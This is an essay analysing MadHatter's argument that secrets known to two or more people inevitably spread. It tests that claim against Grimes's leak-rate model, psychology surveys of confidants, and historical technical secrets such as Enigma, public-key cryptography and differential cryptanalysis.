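# Information hazards and the saying that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead

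## The saying, information hazards and MadHatter's argument

An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The standard example is the design of a nuclear weapon, but the term also covers harms as minor as spoiling the ending of a film. Anyone who comes across such information has to choose whether to publish it, share it with a few people or keep quiet. A writer who goes by the name MadHatter (2023) posted *My Mental Model of Infohazards* on 23 November on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and the risks from artificial intelligence. The post starts from the old saying that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead. It reaches the unusual conclusion that once two or more people know a dangerous finding, everyone will eventually learn it, and that whoever has it should warn the authorities and then publish.

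### True information that can do harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from the actual or possible spread of true information, when that information could either do damage directly or help somebody to do it. He excludes false statements, such as telling patients that a carcinogenic drug is safe, because it is usually obvious how they cause harm. He also excludes orders. A dictator's command to invade conveys information of a kind and causes plenty of harm, but the way it does so is trivial. Nor does he count harm that somebody is right to inflict. Police who learn where a criminal is hiding can use the knowledge against him, but that is a hazard only from the criminal's point of view.

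An information hazard is a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be one even if the technology later turns out to be safe, as the research group Convergence Analysis stresses in an explanation of the term. The group prefers "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, to keep the term from covering all of biology. Calling something an information hazard therefore does not settle what to do about it. Bostrom was compiling a catalogue, and declined to weigh the harms in it against the benefits of knowledge.

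He sorts the entries partly by the form in which the information travels. This gives six classes, three of which matter for arguments about secrecy. A *data hazard* lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon or the combination of a safe. An *idea hazard* needs no such detail. A well-prepared physicist may need only the idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb to work out the rest. Sometimes it is enough to learn that a thing is possible. A chess player who is told that the position contains a forced win will find it sooner, even without being shown a move. Similarly, after Hiroshima was bombed in August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb worked, whatever the United States still kept secret about its construction.

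An *attention hazard* can exist even when all the information involved is public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to search through, and pointing out the most potent ones shortens the search. Clumsy attempts to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom gives the harmless example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

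In a script for the video channel Rational Animations, Liu and Writer (the second is a user name) give a more serious example. Soon after the atomic bombings, Manhattan Project scientists published the Smyth report, which explained in general terms how they had made the bomb and told American scientists what they could discuss in public. The second public edition left out a few sentences from the first about an effect that had nearly prevented the reactors at Hanford from running. Soviet researchers noticed the omission and inferred that the effect was important enough for the Americans to want to hide it.

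So "keeping a secret" can mean several things at once. The Americans kept guarding their data after they had revealed the idea, and they drew attention to one fact by trying to guard it too late.

### Exfohazards

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard does not specify who is harmed. A spoiler, for example, harms only the person who hears it. Convergence Analysis observes that some people use the term only for dangers to the person who has the information, which leaves out information about weapons and pathogens, where the concept is most useful.

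In a 2020 lecture that Liu and Writer summarise, Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute distinguished direct information hazards, which endanger whoever learns them, from external ones, which allow somebody to harm people more generally, through malice or incompetence. The joke in the Monty Python sketch that makes its hearers laugh themselves to death is a direct hazard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, called an external hazard an *exfohazard*, and that community still uses the word for knowledge that endangers others more than the person who has it. Liu and Writer's historical example is a simpler way of making fentanyl, which someone published anonymously online in the 1990s. Illegal laboratories took it up and produced far more of the drug, which mostly killed people who had not read the method.

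MadHatter writes "infohazard" throughout, but the argument is about exfohazards. It does not apply to spoilers, for example, since nobody needs government clearance to reveal the ending of a novel. Most of the cases raised in the post's comments were exfohazards, such as explosives and uranium enrichment equipment. The exception was a proof that free will does not exist, which a commenter suggested as an example of knowledge that is both useless and dangerous. MadHatter took it as support for openness, since philosophers already tell the public that free will may not exist and people go about their lives much as before.

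### The saying

The saying is older than MadHatter's wording, and the number of people in it has varied. Benjamin Franklin printed the best-known version, "Three may keep a Secret, if two of them are dead", in *Poor Richard's Almanack* for 1735. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2024), in *Request scans of Poor Richard's Almanack for 1735*, places it in the month of July, based on the US National Archives' online edition. Colonial Williamsburg, the history museum in Virginia, cites an expert on proverbs who estimates that Franklin coined about 5 percent of the almanack's sayings and collected the rest, sometimes reworking them.

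This one had been in print for almost two centuries. In John Heywood's verse dialogue of proverbs, from 1546, an old woman secretly visits the narrator to complain about her husband. He warns her that the two of them are already one too many, for men say that "Three maie keepe a counsell, if two be awaie" ("counsell" here means a secret). Heywood's "men say" suggests that the line was already well known. In his version, two of the three need only be absent, not dead.

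The distrust behind the proverb goes back further. In the *Tale of Melibee*, one of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, Prudence advises her husband to tell his plans to neither friend nor foe, since he will hardly find anyone able to keep them secret. She allows an exception if he is sure that telling someone will leave him better off. She also cites Seneca's reasoning that a man who cannot hide his own secret should not ask someone else to hide it.

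A two-person form of the saying appears in *Romeo and Juliet*, from about 1595. Juliet's nurse, wondering whether Romeo's servant is discreet, quotes it as "Two may keep counsel, putting one away". MadHatter's version involves two people, as in Shakespeare, and a death, as in Franklin. It is unclear who first combined the two.

Other versions of the saying allow that two living people can keep a secret. In the Folio text (Internet Shakespeare Editions, *The Tragedie of Titus Andronicus*), Aaron asks how many women have seen his newborn child. The nurse counts the midwife, herself and the empress. "Two may keepe counsell, when the third's away", he replies, and kills her. He also plans to kill the midwife, so he apparently doesn't fully trust the proverb. A Spanish saying also sets the limit at two. Word Histories' *two is company, three is a crowd* (2020) reproduces the translator John Stevens's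 gloss from a 1706 dictionary, which says the Spanish think three people are too many to keep a secret and too few to be merry.

The difference matters because MadHatter's argument depends on the number of people who know the secret. Heywood, Franklin and the nurse in *Romeo and Juliet* all say that only one person can keep a secret, while the Spanish version says that two can. An argument based on the Spanish version would apply only once a third person knew the secret.

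### The five rules

MadHatter wrote the post as a dissent from the habits of the alignment community, the people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, many of whom read LessWrong. MadHatter described the rules as "wildly divergent" from that community's accepted views, and said the aim was less to spread them than to learn why so few people shared them. MadHatter named one main influence, a LessWrong writer called jessicata, whom MadHatter had never met but whose public writings were the source of much of the framework. MadHatter expected the post to be unpopular and hesitated to cite her, but decided that someone arguing for disclosure should disclose the influence.

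The argument comes as a list of bullet points. Numbered in the order in which they stand, the five rules are these:

1. Two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead.
2. Nothing can be all that dangerous if literally everyone knows how it works.
3. The only stable numbers of people who know a secret are therefore zero, one and everyone.
4. A secret that more than one person knows, but not everyone, is therefore a bid for advantage and makes nobody safer.
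5. Anyone who knows a supposed infohazard, and who knows or strongly suspects that at least one other person has it, therefore has a moral duty to broadcast it, after some process of responsible disclosure with their local government.

The remaining bullet points are about life in a community that contains both "infohoarders", who keep information hazards secret, and "infopandoras", who follow the rules and publish. The argument for publishing does not depend on these points.

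MadHatter takes rules 1 and 2 as premises and argues for neither in the post. He considers rule 1 "pretty uncontroversial" and guesses that rule 2 is the crux of the disagreement with the alignment community. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, agreed that rule 2 was the crux and found it odd that the post included no argument for it. Their exchange makes up most of the 34 comments, and in it Byrnes raised cases such as an easy recipe for a new pandemic. In defense of rule 2, MadHatter replied that every dangerous process has some rate-limiting step, a bottleneck such as a scarce material or machine, and that governments can regulate that step if they want to badly enough.

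Rule 3 is an inference from rule 1. A holder is a person who knows the secret well enough to reveal it, and *n* is the number of holders. If *n* is zero, nobody can reveal the secret. If *n* is one, the only holder can stay silent. If *n* is two or more, rule 1 implies that somebody will eventually tell an outsider, which increases *n*. Rule 1 then applies to the larger group, and *n* stops growing only when everyone knows. The proverb by itself covers only the first leak, so this conclusion assumes that each larger group keeps leaking to new people. The number of holders can also increase through rediscovery, when an outsider finds the same thing independently. The five rules leave this out, though it can happen even when *n* is zero or one.

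MadHatter derives rule 4 from rule 2, but the reasoning also uses rule 3. If the secret is bound to reach everybody (rule 3) and is not very dangerous once it has (rule 2), then the holders are only delaying its spread to gain a head start. MadHatter puts this in terms of monkeys who want more bananas and a higher seat in the tree. Rule 4 thus combines the claim that restricted secrecy protects no one with the claim that the holders want power. The second claim comes from MadHatter's political outlook, which MadHatter called "anarcho-realist" in the comments. MadHatter explained that most people see power as a mix of good and bad things, while an anarcho-realist sees it as a mix of bad and good things, and suggested that this difference in emphasis lay behind much of the quarrel with Byrnes.

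MadHatter presents rule 5, which is about what people ought to do, as following from the first four rules, which are only descriptive. This inference also requires a moral premise, roughly that nobody should keep a secret for the sake of an advantage when keeping it protects no one.

The duty begins only when a second person learns of the finding. A sole discoverer may keep quiet for good, because a secret held by one person is stable. But asking a colleague for advice or reporting the finding to a government office triggers the duty.

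Responsible disclosure, the condition attached to the duty, is a practice from computer security. The finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then tells the public after an agreed delay. Byrnes pressed MadHatter on what this would mean for a pandemic recipe. MadHatter suggested starting from the security industry's customary 90 days if the health authorities refused to engage, and waiting much longer if they did, which gave a figure of 90 days "plus or minus a few decades". MadHatter conceded that the post had left out something important here and promised to add it, but the text still has only the original phrase about a process with one's local government.

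MadHatter attached a caveat to rule 3 that affects everything after it, which is that "permanently stable" differs from "stable for a long time". MadHatter guessed that this distinction mattered more to other people. Suppose three colleagues keep a finding secret for forty years, and then one of them talks. Three was an unstable number under rule 3, but nobody learned the finding from them for forty years. A person who hopes to keep a secret forever has reason to despair at that, but someone who only needs to keep it until a vaccine is ready may be quite content, and can accept rule 3 while rejecting rule 4.

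## How likely a shared secret is to leak

Little of the argument under MadHatter's post was about rule 1. Even Martin Randall, a commenter who doubted that all the reasoning held up, used the saying as a premise in a rival sketch. Taken literally, though, rule 1 implies that two living people who share a secret always end up revealing it, however careful they are. A single pair who died without revealing a secret would refute this, but nobody else would know that they had. The version worth testing is about how often people reveal shared secrets, and therefore how long a secret is likely to last among two, thirty or a thousand people.

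### Thirty people at one company

Conjecture, an AI alignment research company, calculated the risk of leaks in its policy for handling information hazards among its staff. The policy is based on the view that "trust does not scale". If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99^30, or 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. Conjecture concludes that secrets it shares with the whole company will leak. That conclusion is fair at 95% and 90%, but at 99% it is more likely that nobody leaks anything.

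For two people, the same multiplication gives 98%, 90% and 81%. Two fairly unreliable colleagues, each with a one in ten chance of talking, would still keep the secret about four times out of five.

The multiplication is valid only if people leak or stay silent independently of one another. Colleagues rarely do, because they work under the same rules and on the same computers, and a company that has hired one careful person has probably hired others. If discretion clusters in this way, the chance that everyone stays silent is higher than the product. In the extreme case, where either all 30 keep the secret or all 30 leak it, the chance is the same as for one person, 99%, 95% or 90%. Other patterns of dependence can push the chance below the product, but not by much when each person has a 1% chance of leaking, because the chance of a leak among 30 such people cannot exceed 30%.

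The calculation also leaves out time, which matters more, although the policy says elsewhere that a secret is easier to keep for one month than for ten years. If 99% is each person's chance of staying silent for one year, the group of 30 has a 74% chance of keeping the secret for a year but only a 5% chance of keeping it for ten. If 99% is each person's chance of staying silent over a forty-year career, the group has a 74% chance of keeping the secret for all forty years, and each person's chance of leaking it is only about 1 in 4,000 a year.

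### A model with time in it

David Robert Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) models how long some popular conspiracy theories, including a faked moon landing and a suppressed cure for cancer, could have stayed secret if they were true. Grimes assumed that a leak by any one participant, deliberate or accidental, would expose the conspiracy. He left out exposure by outsiders, so the model does not cover rediscovery.

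Let *p* be the leak rate, the chance that a given holder reveals the secret in a given year. The chance that this holder stays silent for the year is 1 − *p*. If there are *n* holders and they act independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them leaks is whatever remains:

yearly hazard = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is small and the group is not enormous, this is very nearly *n* times *p*, so twice as many holders means twice the hazard. Grimes then treats leaks as a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that arrive at random at a steady average rate. In such a process the chance that no leak occurs in *t* years is e^(−hazard × *t*), which gives

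probability of a leak within *t* years = 1 − e^(−hazard × *t*)

The process is memoryless, so holders who have kept quiet for thirty years are as likely to talk in the next year as they were in the first. The time by which a leak is as likely as not, a kind of half-life, is 0.693 divided by the hazard.

This version holds only while *n* stays the same, but Grimes also applied it, incorrectly, to groups that shrink as their members die. For 5,000 holders whose number halves every ten years, each with a leak rate of 5 in a million, his original graph showed the probability of exposure peaking at 12% after 14 years and then declining. This probability cannot decline, because a secret that has leaked stays leaked. Five weeks later Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced hazard × *t* with the integral of the hazard over time, which adds up each moment's hazard as the group changes. The corrected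 curves never fall. The one for the shrinking group of 5,000 levels off at about 30%, because eventually too few holders remain to add much risk.

Grimes estimated the leak rate, *p*, from three secrets that insiders had exposed. For each, he assumed that the probability of a leak had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, then solved the formula for *p*.

PRISM was a programme of mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes counted 30,000 people and six years, for a leak rate of 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about 4 in a million a year. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld penicillin from them after doctors knew that it worked. Peter Buxtun exposed the study in 1972. With 6,700 people and 25 years, the rate is 4.20 × 10⁻⁶. In the third case, the Federal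 Bureau of Investigation (FBI) used unsound forensic tests, and FBI employee Frederic Whitehurst made this public in 1998. With 500 people and six years, the rate is 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 4,000. Conjecture's 99% happens to give about the same rate when it covers a forty-year career.

Grimes presents all three estimates as lower limits on *p*, since he counted as many people as he could and took the longest realistic durations. They are lower limits only if the 50% assumption holds, and a single case cannot confirm that. In his model, half of all secrets with a given hazard come out before the probability of exposure reaches 50%. An exposure after six years may mean that the holders were likely to leak the secret, or that they were unlucky.

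### The saying in the model

Grimes (2021) returned to the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. He quotes Franklin's version of the proverb and a similar remark by Machiavelli, and writes that his results give them "quantitative support". But the smallest group he considers in that paper has 25,000 members. At the leak rate he uses, Franklin's three people would have an even chance of keeping their secret for more than 56,000 years.

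That is the lowest of his estimated leak rates. At the highest, the FBI rate, two people would have an even chance of keeping a secret for about 1,400 years, 100 people for about 29 years, and 1,000 people for about 3 years. The model therefore supports the saying much better for large organisations than for two people. For two people to have only an even chance of keeping a secret for ten years, each would have to leak at a rate of about 3.5% a year, 144 times the FBI rate.

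Going from one holder to two also makes less difference in the model than in the saying. Because *p* covers accidents such as a mislaid document, even a sole holder has a leak hazard, half that of a pair. MadHatter counts one as a stable number, but in the model a sole holder is stable only if their leak rate is exactly zero, in which case two such holders are stable too.

In the original model with a constant *n*, a leak becomes certain in the long run for any leak rate above zero, which is roughly what rule 1 implies. But *n* stays constant only if somebody replaces the holders who die. Two colleagues who each have forty years to live, and who tell no successor, have 80 person-years in which to leak the secret. At the FBI rate, the chance that either of them ever does so is about 2%. In the other 98% of cases, the number of holders falls from two to one and then to zero, which MadHatter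 also calls stable. Under rule 3, a secret known to two people is bound to spread, but both may die before it does.

It therefore matters whether the people who know a secret are replaced. A laboratory that trains a new employee whenever an old one leaves keeps the hazard going indefinitely. So does a government that keeps the details in a file, since each new archivist may learn them.

Another flaw in Grimes's model affects only its results for very large groups. The yearly hazard is a probability, so it can never exceed 1, but the Poisson formula uses it as a rate, which has no such limit. As a result, the modelled chance of a leak takes at least three years to reach 95%, however many people know. In the 2021 article he worked in weeks, so the limit became 1 a week. For the 886,640 drug company employees he counts there, the weekly version reaches 95% after 45 weeks, while the yearly version,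 with practically the same leak rate, takes about 160 weeks. For two holders, the choice of unit makes no noticeable difference.

### Who knew, and who listened

Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that the three cases cannot support conclusions like these. He believes conspiracy theories should be judged on their evidence, and some of his examples do not help his case. His criticisms of the estimates are still sound, and they do not all imply errors in the same direction.

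The criticism with the largest effect concerns the head counts. The PRISM estimate uses the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. The Tuskegee estimate uses the 6,700 officers of the whole Public Health Service in recent times, although its much smaller venereal disease division ran the study. Grimes acknowledged both problems, and reasoned that too high a count could only make *p* too low, which favours the conspirators. That choice was cautious for his purposes but incautious for judging the saying, because a low *p* makes two people look excellent at keeping secrets.

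If only 30 people knew about PRISM, the estimate of *p* rises a thousandfold, to about 0.4% a year. For a secret held by two people, the time after which a leak becomes as likely as not then drops from about 85,000 years to 85. The table shows how much this time, in years, depends on the number of people assumed to have known about PRISM.

| Number of holders | PRISM rate, counting 30,000 people | FBI rate, counting 500 people | PRISM rate, if only 30 people knew |
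|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85,000 | 1,400 | 85 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 280 | 17 |
| 100 | 1,700 | 29 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 170 | 3 | 0.7 |

The figure of 30 is only an illustration, but it is close to a real count from the FBI case. According to Grimes, 28 analysts specifically compared hairs under a microscope, and a later review found that at least 26 of them had given misleading testimony. If only those 28 knew the secret, the leak rate is again about 0.4%, and the estimated time before a secret shared by two people leaks is about 79 years. Grimes preferred a figure of 500 because Whitehurst's complaints went well beyond hair analysis.

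Overcounting the people who know a secret matters less when a leak rate estimated from one large organisation is applied to another. Grimes assigned the moon-landing hoax 411,000 participants, the peak workforce of the US space agency NASA. Hagen thinks a few hundred people might have been in a position to expose it. If one employee in a thousand knew the secret at both the NSA and NASA, *p* would be too low and *n* too high by the same factor, and the errors would cancel because the hazard depends on *n* multiplied by *p*. They would not cancel for two people who both certainly know the secret, because *n* would be correct and *p* would still be too low.

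Even with the correction, rule 1 is still wrong as a claim about the near future, because 85 years is longer than most pairs of colleagues have left to live. PRISM's six years would imply a leak rate of 3.5% a year only if just three or four people had known about the programme. The Tuskegee case cannot imply a rate that high, because at 3.5% a year even one person who knew the secret alone would have had less than an even chance of staying silent for 25 years.

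Hagen also discusses an earlier critique by Dentith, who observed that none of the three people behind the exposures was a conspirator. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst each came across something that others were doing and objected to it. Dentith concluded that the cases don't measure what the model is about. Hagen accepts only part of this, since all three men worked inside the institutions concerned and insiders are more likely than outsiders to find out. The saying applies to anyone who knows enough to reveal the secret, so it hardly matters whether they took part in the scheme. But Dentith's observation shows that the people who know a secret are hard to count, because a list of those officially in on it leaves out anyone who stumbled on it.

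Another of Hagen's objections works against rule 1. Grimes drew his sample entirely from secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many did not. If, for every secret like the FBI's that came out within six years, nine others of the same size did not, the chance of a leak in six years would be 10% instead of 50%. The leak rate would fall to about a seventh of the published figure, and two holders would have nearly 10,000 years before a leak became as likely as not. Grimes conceded that using exposed cases might bias *p* upwards, but he expected his cautious choices elsewhere to outweigh this. He also pointed to how quickly even a fairly small conspiracy like Watergate was exposed, but Watergate is another secret that came out. The size of the bias is unknown, and collecting more scandals would not reveal it.

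The model also assumes that a leak succeeds, but Hagen shows that some leaks failed even in the cases behind the estimates. In 2006, seven years before Snowden, the technician Mark Klein alleged that his employer, AT&T, was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Congress took an interest, but little came of it. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information, with not much more effect. Snowden differed from them in bringing proof. In the Tuskegee case, Buxtun tried repeatedly before anyone paid attention, and a group of Black professionals who sent an editorial about the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* got no response.

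Hagen uses these episodes to argue that conspiracies can survive leaks. They also imply that people talk more often than Grimes's figures suggest, because his *p* measures only successful exposures. Failed exposures may still matter for an information hazard. The public had to believe Klein before his disclosure could have much effect, whereas one competent reader can test a working method for doing something dangerous, even if nobody else believes it. But a disclosure that most people ignore produces far less than the universal knowledge that rule 3 predicts.

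Tuskegee is the weakest of the three cases as evidence about silence. The researchers hid the nature of the disease and of the study from the men, but they published reports on the study in medical journals while it was going on. Hagen also disputes the period of 25 years. Grimes counted from 1947, because he held that the study became unethical once penicillin was available, whereas Hagen counts from 1932, when the deception began. A period of 40 years would lower the estimate of *p* from 4.20 to about 2.6 in a million. But neither estimate measures how well 6,700 people can keep a secret if the information was in print all along.

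Hagen and Grimes largely agree that the risk of a leak depends on the number of people who know a secret and on their circumstances. Hagen accepts that a larger group is more prone to exposure, other things being equal, but insists that they seldom are equal, because some people keep secrets for a living and some organisations divide the work so that few participants understand it. Grimes expects *p* to vary with how much the participants have at stake, and thinks that secrets survive mainly because few people know them. Neither position supports the saying's claim that two people are too many to keep a secret.

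### What confidants do with secrets

Scandals provide only a few cases, and the number of people who knew each secret is uncertain. Psychologists can instead ask many people what they did with the secrets they learned. Jessica Salerno and Slepian (2022) describe their paper, *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People's Secrets*, as the first investigation of when and why people reveal somebody else's secrets.

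In one of their studies, 150 people were asked about 20 kinds of secret, from theft and infidelity to planning a surprise. For each kind, they reported whether they had ever learned that someone they knew had such a secret, and whether they had told anyone. They had learned 2,064 secrets and revealed 620, or 30%. They could have learned some of those secrets through gossip or by accident, so another study asked 152 different people only about secrets that the owner had told them directly. They had been told 1,843 and had passed on 475, or 26%. Salerno told ASU News (2022) that the researchers had expected the rate to drop much more.

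The rate varied with the subject of the secret. Confidants passed on 13% of secrets about a habit or addiction unrelated to drugs, 16% of those about an abortion and 31% of those about a lie. All these figures come from the confidants themselves, and some may have forgotten a betrayal or preferred not to admit it.

A rate of 26% seems to support the proverb much better, since two independent confidants with that record would both keep a secret only 55% of the time. However, the percentage cannot be converted directly into a yearly leak rate, because the participants did not report how long they had known each secret. If they had known the secrets for about eight years on average, the rate would be around 3.5% a year, which would give two holders an even chance of keeping a secret for ten years. If the average were three years, a pair would have an even chance of keeping a secret for about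 four years, and if it were twenty, for about 24. On any of these assumptions, ordinary confidants are far more likely to leak a secret in a given year than the people in Grimes's scandals appear to be.

These conversions assume a steady leak rate, which may be wrong. Most people who pass on a secret may do so within days, while it is news, and those who keep it for the first month may keep it for life. Or a few talkative people may do most of the telling. Either pattern would make an old secret safer than a new one, so assuming a steady rate would overstate the risk in later years.

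The surveys also count a secret as revealed if the confidant told one other person. That is a leak in the sense of the saying, but the secret will reach everybody only if the new holders keep telling others. How far it spreads depends on the average number of new people each holder tells. If the average stays below one, each round of telling reaches fewer people than the last, and the chain eventually dies out. Confidants talked in 26% of cases, so they would have to tell nearly four people each time to bring the average up to one. Salerno and Slepian did not ask how many people heard. A later review, *Revealing secrets* (Christine Nguyen and Slepian, 2022), reports that even less is known about what happens after a secret reaches a third party. Gossip may well stop after a step or two, but one holder who posts the secret online can push the average across all holders above one.

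Secrets often spread mainly through their owners. Nguyen and Slepian cite an estimate that people keep only about a third of their secrets entirely to themselves. They confide the rest, usually to get help or support. Someone who finds a dangerous result may want to tell a colleague for similar reasons, such as to check the work or share the worry. Some secrets have to be shared. *Secrets and Misperceptions* contrasts secrets that need only one person with those, such as a complex crime, that several people must coordinate. Building a nuclear weapon requires that kind of coordination, while a single researcher can reach some findings alone.

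The 26% figure may not apply well to technical secrets, because Salerno and Slepian found that moral outrage was an important reason for telling. In their first experiment, participants imagined overhearing a friend's secret, and 34% said they would reveal one they considered morally wrong, compared with 14% for one they did not. The effect was less consistent for real secrets that people had confided. Harsher moral judgment of these secrets did not raise the overall rate of telling, but confidants who felt outrage and thought exposure was a fitting punishment were still more likely to tell.

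Grimes's estimates may also overstate the leak rate for findings such as a software flaw or a dangerous biological method. All three of his cases involved misconduct, and the men who exposed them objected to what they had found. A flaw or a method is not in itself anyone's misdeed, so a holder has nobody to punish by revealing it. But a holder who comes to regard the secrecy itself as wrong does have a reason to reveal it. Under MadHatter's rules 4 and 5, a shared secret is a bid for advantage and decent people should break it. A group is much more likely to leak if it includes someone who accepts those rules.

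Loyalty also affects personal and institutional secrets differently. According to Nguyen and Slepian, people are more discreet when they are satisfied with their relationship with the person who confided in them, and less discreet when they feel close to somebody who would like to know. A researcher may feel little personal loyalty to an institution but faces dismissal or prosecution for revealing its secrets, penalties that rarely follow from gossip about a friend. Most listeners find technical details dull, but the few who want them, such as rival laboratories and foreign intelligence services, may be willing to pay.

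People who keep secrets professionally can be tempted to let others know that they have one. David Bergman (2026), in *This article explains the secrecy paradox, but don't tell anyone!*, quotes a military joke that it is no fun being secret if you can't tell anyone. He studied a Swedish internet thread, then more than 16 years old, about a large underground command centre that the government had supposedly built for a third world war. A small core of users dominated the discussion, and some gained standing by hinting that they knew the location and would never post it. The thread shows that hinting can be rewarded, but Bergman deliberately did not check whether any of the users did know, so it is no evidence that insiders can hint for years without giving the location away. Hinting about a bunker is fairly harmless as long as its location stays hidden, but with an idea hazard, a remark that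 some dangerous thing has turned out to be possible can be enough to send a capable listener looking for the method.

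## How long real technical secrets lasted

Grimes estimated his leak rates from misconduct that insiders exposed. Rule 3 is meant to cover information that is dangerous in itself, so technical secrets that groups tried to keep are a better test of it. The rule predicts that a secret known to two people will spread to everyone because the holders talk. A secret can also be lost in at least two other ways. A rival may steal it, by breaking in or by recruiting one of the holders, and then have its own reasons to keep quiet. Or an outsider may rediscover it, however discreet the holders were.

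### Thirty-four years of silence about Enigma

During the Second World War, the German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with the Enigma machine. Polish mathematicians had first broken Enigma in 1932 and showed the British and French how in July 1939. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read their first wartime Enigma messages in January 1940. By early 1945, about 9,000 people worked there and at its outstations, and officers at military headquarters received the results.

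The British public heard almost nothing about this until 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, who had organised the delivery of decrypts to commanders, published *The Ultra Secret* and the government did not stop him. Someone who knew the secret did reveal it, but only after 34 years. At the lowest leak rate in Grimes's model, a secret known to 9,000 people would have had about a 70% chance of leaking in that time.

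The secret leaked several times, but none of these leaks started the chain of telling that rule 3 predicts. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent, worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943 and passed decrypts to Moscow. The Soviet government had no wish to help Germany, so it kept the secret. Two captured Polish officers who had led the prewar work admitted to German interrogators that Poland had once read Enigma, but persuaded them that later changes to the machine had put an end to it. A Polish historian described the Polish success in a 1967 book, and Gustave Bertrand, a retired French intelligence officer, did so in one published in 1973. Few English-speaking readers noticed either book.

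The wartime secrecy was valuable because Germany would have changed its ciphers if it had known they had been broken. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley Park veteran who became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, thought the war would have lasted at least two years longer without the decrypts. The 29 years of silence after 1945 are harder to justify. The silence may have helped Britain read the messages of countries that still trusted similar machines, but it also kept Colossus, an early electronic computer that the codebreakers used against a different German cipher, out of histories of computing until the 1970s.

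### Two secrets that outsiders found for themselves

In January 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in a report that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Cryptographers now call this public-key cryptography, and it protects most internet traffic. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different one soon afterwards. An uncertain number of other people knew, including officials at GCHQ and at the NSA in the United States.

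Apparently none of them leaked the methods. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the idea and an equivalent of Williamson's method in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an equivalent of Cocks's in 1977. The idea had been secret for six years, and Cocks's method for less than four. GCHQ gained very little from the delay because it hardly used the methods in those years.

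GCHQ then kept quiet for two more decades about having been first. Diffie heard a rumour and visited Ellis in 1982, but Ellis told him little except that the outsiders had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had. The agency let Cocks tell the story publicly in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Well over two people had kept GCHQ's priority out of print for 27 years, although the idea itself, the valuable part of the secret, had become public after six.

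Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking ciphers by comparing what a cipher does to pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Patterns in the results reveal information about the key. A team of about ten people at IBM discovered the technique in 1974 while designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and strengthened the design against it. The NSA already knew the technique. After discussions with the agency, IBM kept both the technique and the reasons for its design choices secret. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, explained in 1994 that publishing those reasons would have revealed a method that worked against many ciphers, and that the United States would have lost its lead in the field.

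Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, rediscovered the technique and published it in 1990, 16 years after IBM found it. The delay preserved the American lead but left cipher designers elsewhere without a warning. FEAL, a cipher that Japanese engineers published in 1987, turned out to be vulnerable to the technique.

Rule 3 is right that both secrets ended, but wrong about the cause. Neither secret would have lasted longer if all but one of its holders had died, as in the saying.

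### Physicists who stopped publishing

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in exile, had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. After German chemists reported the fission of uranium in January 1939, he asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing results on whether fission could sustain a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined. On 22 April it published an important measurement in *Nature*, and two days later two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the prospect of a new explosive. A talk by another physicist alerted a different German ministry at about the same time, so Germany would probably have entered the field even if the Paris group had not published.

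Szilard had more success in 1940. He persuaded Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University to withhold a measurement showing that a fairly cheap material would work in a reactor. Louis Turner, at Princeton, agreed to delay a paper about another possible source of atomic energy. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to vet papers for American journals. The arrangement was voluntary at first, and few people knew any one of the withheld results. Some of the papers did not appear until 1946, after the government had decided what it would release.

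The delay in publishing the Fermi group's measurement of graphite may have affected the German nuclear project. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe also measured graphite and wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable. German researchers then relied on heavy water, which was much scarcer. Fermi's figure could have alerted them to the error. Historians disagree about how much difference this would have made, since the German army also considered the cost of purifying graphite and gave the project far fewer resources than the American one had.

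Szilard's colleagues needed to keep the results from Germany for only a few years, so the delay could have succeeded even if two of the papers they withheld were worthless as secrets by 1950.

### Compartments and spies

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. *Life* magazine estimated in August 1945 that only a few dozen had known the project's full meaning and perhaps a thousand others had known that it involved atoms. Those figures look too low, because several hundred scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory knew that they were designing a bomb. Still, most employees did not know the secret. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each person to know everything their job required and nothing else. He called this compartmentalisation "the very heart of security".

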